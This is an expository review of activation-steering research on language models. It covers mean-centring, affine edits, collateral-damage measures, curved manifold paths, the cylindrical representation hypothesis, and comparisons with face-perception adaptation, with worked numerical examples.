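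Whether a steering vector needs a reference point depends on how researchers obtain it. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) treats an activation vector as αf + b + v, where f is the direction for some property of the text, such as being a fantasy story, b is an offset shared by all texts, and v is everything else. Averaging the activations over many fantasy stories cancels most of v and leaves αf + b. If αf is (0, 1) and b is (10, 0), the average is (10, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.1 with the fantasy direction. Subtracting the average over general text removes b. This is the same correction as measuring faces from the average face instead of from zero.

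In the language model GPT-2 XL, the researchers listed the words that best matched each genre's vector. The vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sport all had the same top five words without centring, including "enormous" and "massive". After centring, the top matches included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy and "victorious" for sport. In another model, GPT-J, they extracted vectors for six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Adding the centred vectors at layer 15 gave an average accuracy of 45.7%, compared with 29.2% for uncentred ones. But centring didn't help at every layer, and differences in the offset between layers didn't seem to predict where it would.

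Many steering vectors don't need this correction. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that any constant offset cancels when the vector is the difference between two averages, such as the average for happy sentences minus the average for sad ones.

A reference point becomes necessary again when the aim is to set an attribute to a certain level instead of changing it by a certain amount. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, replace the vector v with

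v − proj(v) + proj(v₀) + αr

Here proj is the component along the steering direction, v₀ is the average activation for examples without the behaviour, and r is the average activation for examples with the behaviour minus v₀. Setting α to 0 gives the typical level without the behaviour, and 1 gives the typical level with it.

For example, suppose that the average position along the direction is 6 without the behaviour and 10 with it. Two inputs start at 7 and 9:

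| Edit | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 9 |
| Add r | 11 | 13 |
| Remove the component | 0 | 0 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | 10 | 10 |

Adding r preserves the difference between the inputs, so each one's final level depends on where it started. Removing the component along r makes the levels equal but sets both to zero, well outside the normal range. Marshall and colleagues tested one behaviour, declining a request, in ten language models. The result depended less on the prompt with affine editing than with adding r, though some dependence remained. In one recurrent model, removing the component produced nonsense, while affine editing produced coherent text.

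*Representation Surgery* (2024) derives the best affine edits for making activations match either the target group's mean or both its mean and covariance. The results for the mean justify the usual practice of adding a constant vector.

The expectation therefore holds for setting levels, but it concerns what someone editing the representation needs. Researchers choose v₀, and a better edit doesn't show that the model itself compares inputs with v₀. Similarly, we can't tell from a linear face cell's responses which reference face the brain uses.

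### Side effects across many features

A language model has no short list of attributes to project out. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, therefore measure side effects over all non-target features together. If steering moves an activation vector from h to x, the change along a feature direction f is f·(x − h). Their "collateral damage" is the average of the squares of these changes:

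damage = E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. A step of 3 that has cosines of 0.4, 0.1 and 0 with three other features changes them by 1.2, 0.3 and 0, so the damage is (1.44 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 0.51.

Since nobody can list the features, Nguyen and colleagues replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. Moving in a direction where activations are usually large then counts as more damaging. Like the causal inner product, this replaces the ordinary dot product with one based on the statistics of the model's own vectors. Their method looks for the least damaging vector among those that have the original length and the required cosine with the target direction.

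In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, calculated damage and accuracy had a correlation below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is limited evidence that the damage formula weights the right directions, since stronger steering would increase the calculated damage and reduce accuracy even if it weighted the wrong ones. Better evidence comes from comparing methods at the same steering success rate, where the new method kept accuracy up to 20% higher than simply adding a vector. Correlated features seem to cause side effects in language models, and knowing the correlations helps to reduce those side effects.

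### Leaving the natural range

Shen and colleagues found that edits worked well close to the boundary, but past a distance of about 5 the face no longer looked like the same person. An edit along a projected direction can reach this limit sooner because it needs a longer step. Fewer than one in a million random PGGAN codes have a projection beyond 5 on a given direction.

Extreme caricatures leave the range of real faces in a similar way. In language models, the corresponding failure is incoherent text. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) increased the steering strength in two models. The share of outputs expressing the target concept generally rose to a peak and then fell, while the share of corrupted outputs kept rising.

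But a path can also leave the natural range by passing through the middle. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts through the inside of the circle. Its midpoint is 0.81 from both Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.22 from Saturday, so it isn't clearly any day. The midpoint of the arc from Monday to Thursday is 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday and 2 from Saturday.

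Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as what day comes four days after Monday. The researchers then did the following:

1. They averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer, after reducing them to 64 dimensions with PCA, and drew a smooth curve through the averages.
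2. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer.
3. For each pair of answers, they placed 50 points on the straight line between the two averages and 50 on the curve.
4. They replaced the model's activation with each point in turn and recorded the output probabilities.

On the curved path from Tuesday to Friday, probability moved smoothly through the days in between. On straight paths, it jumped between days that weren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day of the week.

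| Task | Match with distances between outputs: curve / straight line | Deviation from natural outputs: curve / straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 |

The first pair of numbers in each row gives the correlation between distances among the activations and distances along the output curve. The second pair measures how far the outputs strayed from that curve over the whole path. Straight steering strayed 2.8 times as far on average.

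This comparison favours the curve, because the researchers drew it through the average activations for the intermediate answers. It isn't surprising that inserting the average "Wednesday" activation makes the model answer Wednesday. Their reverse experiment is more convincing. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the path through these activations matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

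Two more experiments gave similar results. In one, a language model read sequences of words generated by a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, where each word stood for a position. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved sheet to the activations and could move the model's predictions along one dimension of the grid with little effect on the other. So two attributes can be changed separately even if neither has a single straight direction. In the other experiment, a network predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along a straight path between the activations for two positions, the predicted car was blurred or in an ambiguous place, whereas along the curved path it moved smoothly up the hill. Straight-line distances between the network's activations were almost uncorrelated (0.06) with distances along the output curve.

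Straight and curved steering start and end at the same points, so the curve's advantage is at the points between them. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Friday" may not need it. Wurgaft and colleagues used tasks whose one-word answers have an obvious order, and they leave open whether the method extends to traits such as flattery. They also had to know the order of the answers to draw the curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to remove this requirement by learning the curved surface from the data.

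Straight-line edits probably work better for faces than for weekdays. The average face is still a face, even though almost every real face is far from it, whereas the average of all weekdays isn't a day. Whether an edit fails therefore depends both on how far the edited point is from natural inputs and on what the later stages do with it.

### One direction for every input?

When paths are curved, the best direction depends on the starting point. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports this dependence across clusters of activations within one training set, where steering vectors estimated for separate clusters were far from the single vector estimated for the whole set.

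Gao and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which every concept has one fixed direction. Suppose we want an answer to mention C++ syntax. They define the axis for this input as the vector from the model's representation of the ordinary answer to its representation of a fluent answer with C++ syntax. They assume this axis is a sum of contributions from many concepts, which can overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions.

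Suppose the axis for a new input is (4, 0), the sum of (3, 2) from the target concept and (1, −2) from everything else, whose sideways parts cancel. A steering vector estimated from many inputs rarely lies exactly along this axis. If it is (4, 1), it leans to the same side as the target concept and should work at low strength. If it is (4, −1), it leans towards the other concepts and may work only at higher strength or not at all. Both vectors make the same angle with the axis, so we can't use the angle to predict which will work.

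In higher dimensions, Gao and colleagues summarise the sideways directions with a plane at right angles to the axis. The axis and the positions around it form a cylinder, hence the name "cylindrical representation hypothesis". Some sectors of the plane make steering easier and others make it harder. Gao and colleagues prove that the axis and the steering vector don't determine which sectors make it easier, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis.

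The cancellation holds for any sum of vectors, so the evidence for the hypothesis has to come from experiments. The main experiments used 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics in two models, Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters showed the same patterns. Another language model classified each output as normal, expressing the concept or corrupted. Its labels matched a human's on 94% of 102 outputs.

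To map a cylinder for one input, the researchers optimised a steering vector under 20 length limits and ran PCA on the 20 resulting vectors. They used the first component as the axis and the next two as the plane. Over 2,451 cylinders in Gemma, these three components explained 95% of the variance, and the first alone explained 79%. This is weak evidence for a cylinder because all 20 searches started from the same vector scaled to different lengths, which already favours one dominant component.

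A comparison with random directions is more useful. Across positions in the cylinder, the steered model's loss, a measure of how badly it did at producing the target text, varied by 6.05 along the optimised axis and by 0.51 around it, compared with 1.59 and 0.07 for a random cylinder. Position around the axis seems to matter, though much less than position along it. But random directions in a large space usually have little effect, so the comparison doesn't rule out other shapes.

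They also shrank the sideways part of ordinary steering vectors in 25 steps, leaving the part along the axis unchanged. With a smaller sideways part, the target concept appeared only at higher strengths, and so did corrupted text. The hypothesis predicts both effects. However, shrinking the sideways part also shortens the whole vector, which would be expected to weaken all its effects. Replacing the sideways part with a random one of equal length would separate the two explanations.

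Inputs with similar axes for a concept did not need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.03). This result fits the claim that the favourable sectors are unpredictable, but a noisy measure of the required strength would also produce it. Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that can't be verified directly.

The comparison with faces depends on why a direction fails on some inputs. When face cells switch their preferred axes, the attribute directions change, whereas under the cylindrical hypothesis the directions stay the same and only the mixture of concepts differs. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by estimating a concept's direction separately in several groups of inputs, with other concepts balanced within each group. If the directions are similar across groups but steering still works unevenly, overlap between concepts is the better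 explanation.

### Why adaptation is a poor model of steering

After a person views one face, the next face appears shifted away from it. This adaptation aftereffect resembles steering in reverse, but adaptation changes the gain of the viewer's neurons (how strongly they respond), whereas steering adds to the response itself. Changing the gain multiplies the response, so the size of the effect depends on the input.

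Suppose two opposing units respond to three faces as shown below. Adaptation reduces the first unit's gain by 30%, and steering subtracts 0.15 from its response to every face. A later stage might decode the faces from the logarithm of the ratio of the two units' responses, as in the two-pool model.

| Responses before | Adaptation: change in first unit | Adaptation: change in log ratio | Steering: change in first unit | Steering: change in log ratio |
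|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | −0.24 | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.21 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.36 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | −0.06 | −0.36 | −0.15 | −1.39 |

Adaptation changes neural activity by different amounts for different faces but shifts the appearance of every face equally. Steering adds the same vector to a network's activity for every input, but its effect on the output varies. A uniform aftereffect, such as the one O'Neil and colleagues favoured for age, is therefore not evidence that adaptation adds a constant vector to neural activity.

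Researchers also have less control over adaptation than over steering. They choose a steering vector and the layer where they add it, but an adaptor affects whichever neurons respond to it, possibly at several stages. Stimulating face cells directly while a monkey judges faces would be a closer biological equivalent of steering.

### What successful steering shows

Steering is stronger evidence than a linear probe, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction the researcher added. Any vector that overlaps with a direction the later layers use can steer the output if the step is large enough.

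We can't identify what a vector represents from its effect on the output. Jorgensen and colleagues tried to use vectors to make GPT-2 Small's continuations of toxic comments less toxic. A vector derived from loving texts reduced toxicity more than one derived from non-toxic comments. The vector from loving texts also made the output more positive, so it may have reduced toxicity indirectly.

A direction can have a strong effect without carrying any information. Suppose a layer has two units, where the first represents age and the second is zero for every natural input. If later layers compute age as the first unit plus five times the second, adding (0, 1) changes the answer five times as much as adding (1, 0). The difference between the average activations for two groups of natural inputs would never point along the second unit, but a search for the most effective steering vector could easily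 find that direction.

Exchanging values between natural inputs is a better test. The researcher copies only the component along the candidate direction from a young face to an old one, or the reverse, and checks whether the model's answer changes by as much as it differs between the two faces. Copying along (1, 0) changes the answer by the right amount. Copying along (0, 1) changes nothing, because both faces have a value of zero there, and copying along (1, 1) changes the answer three times as much as it should.
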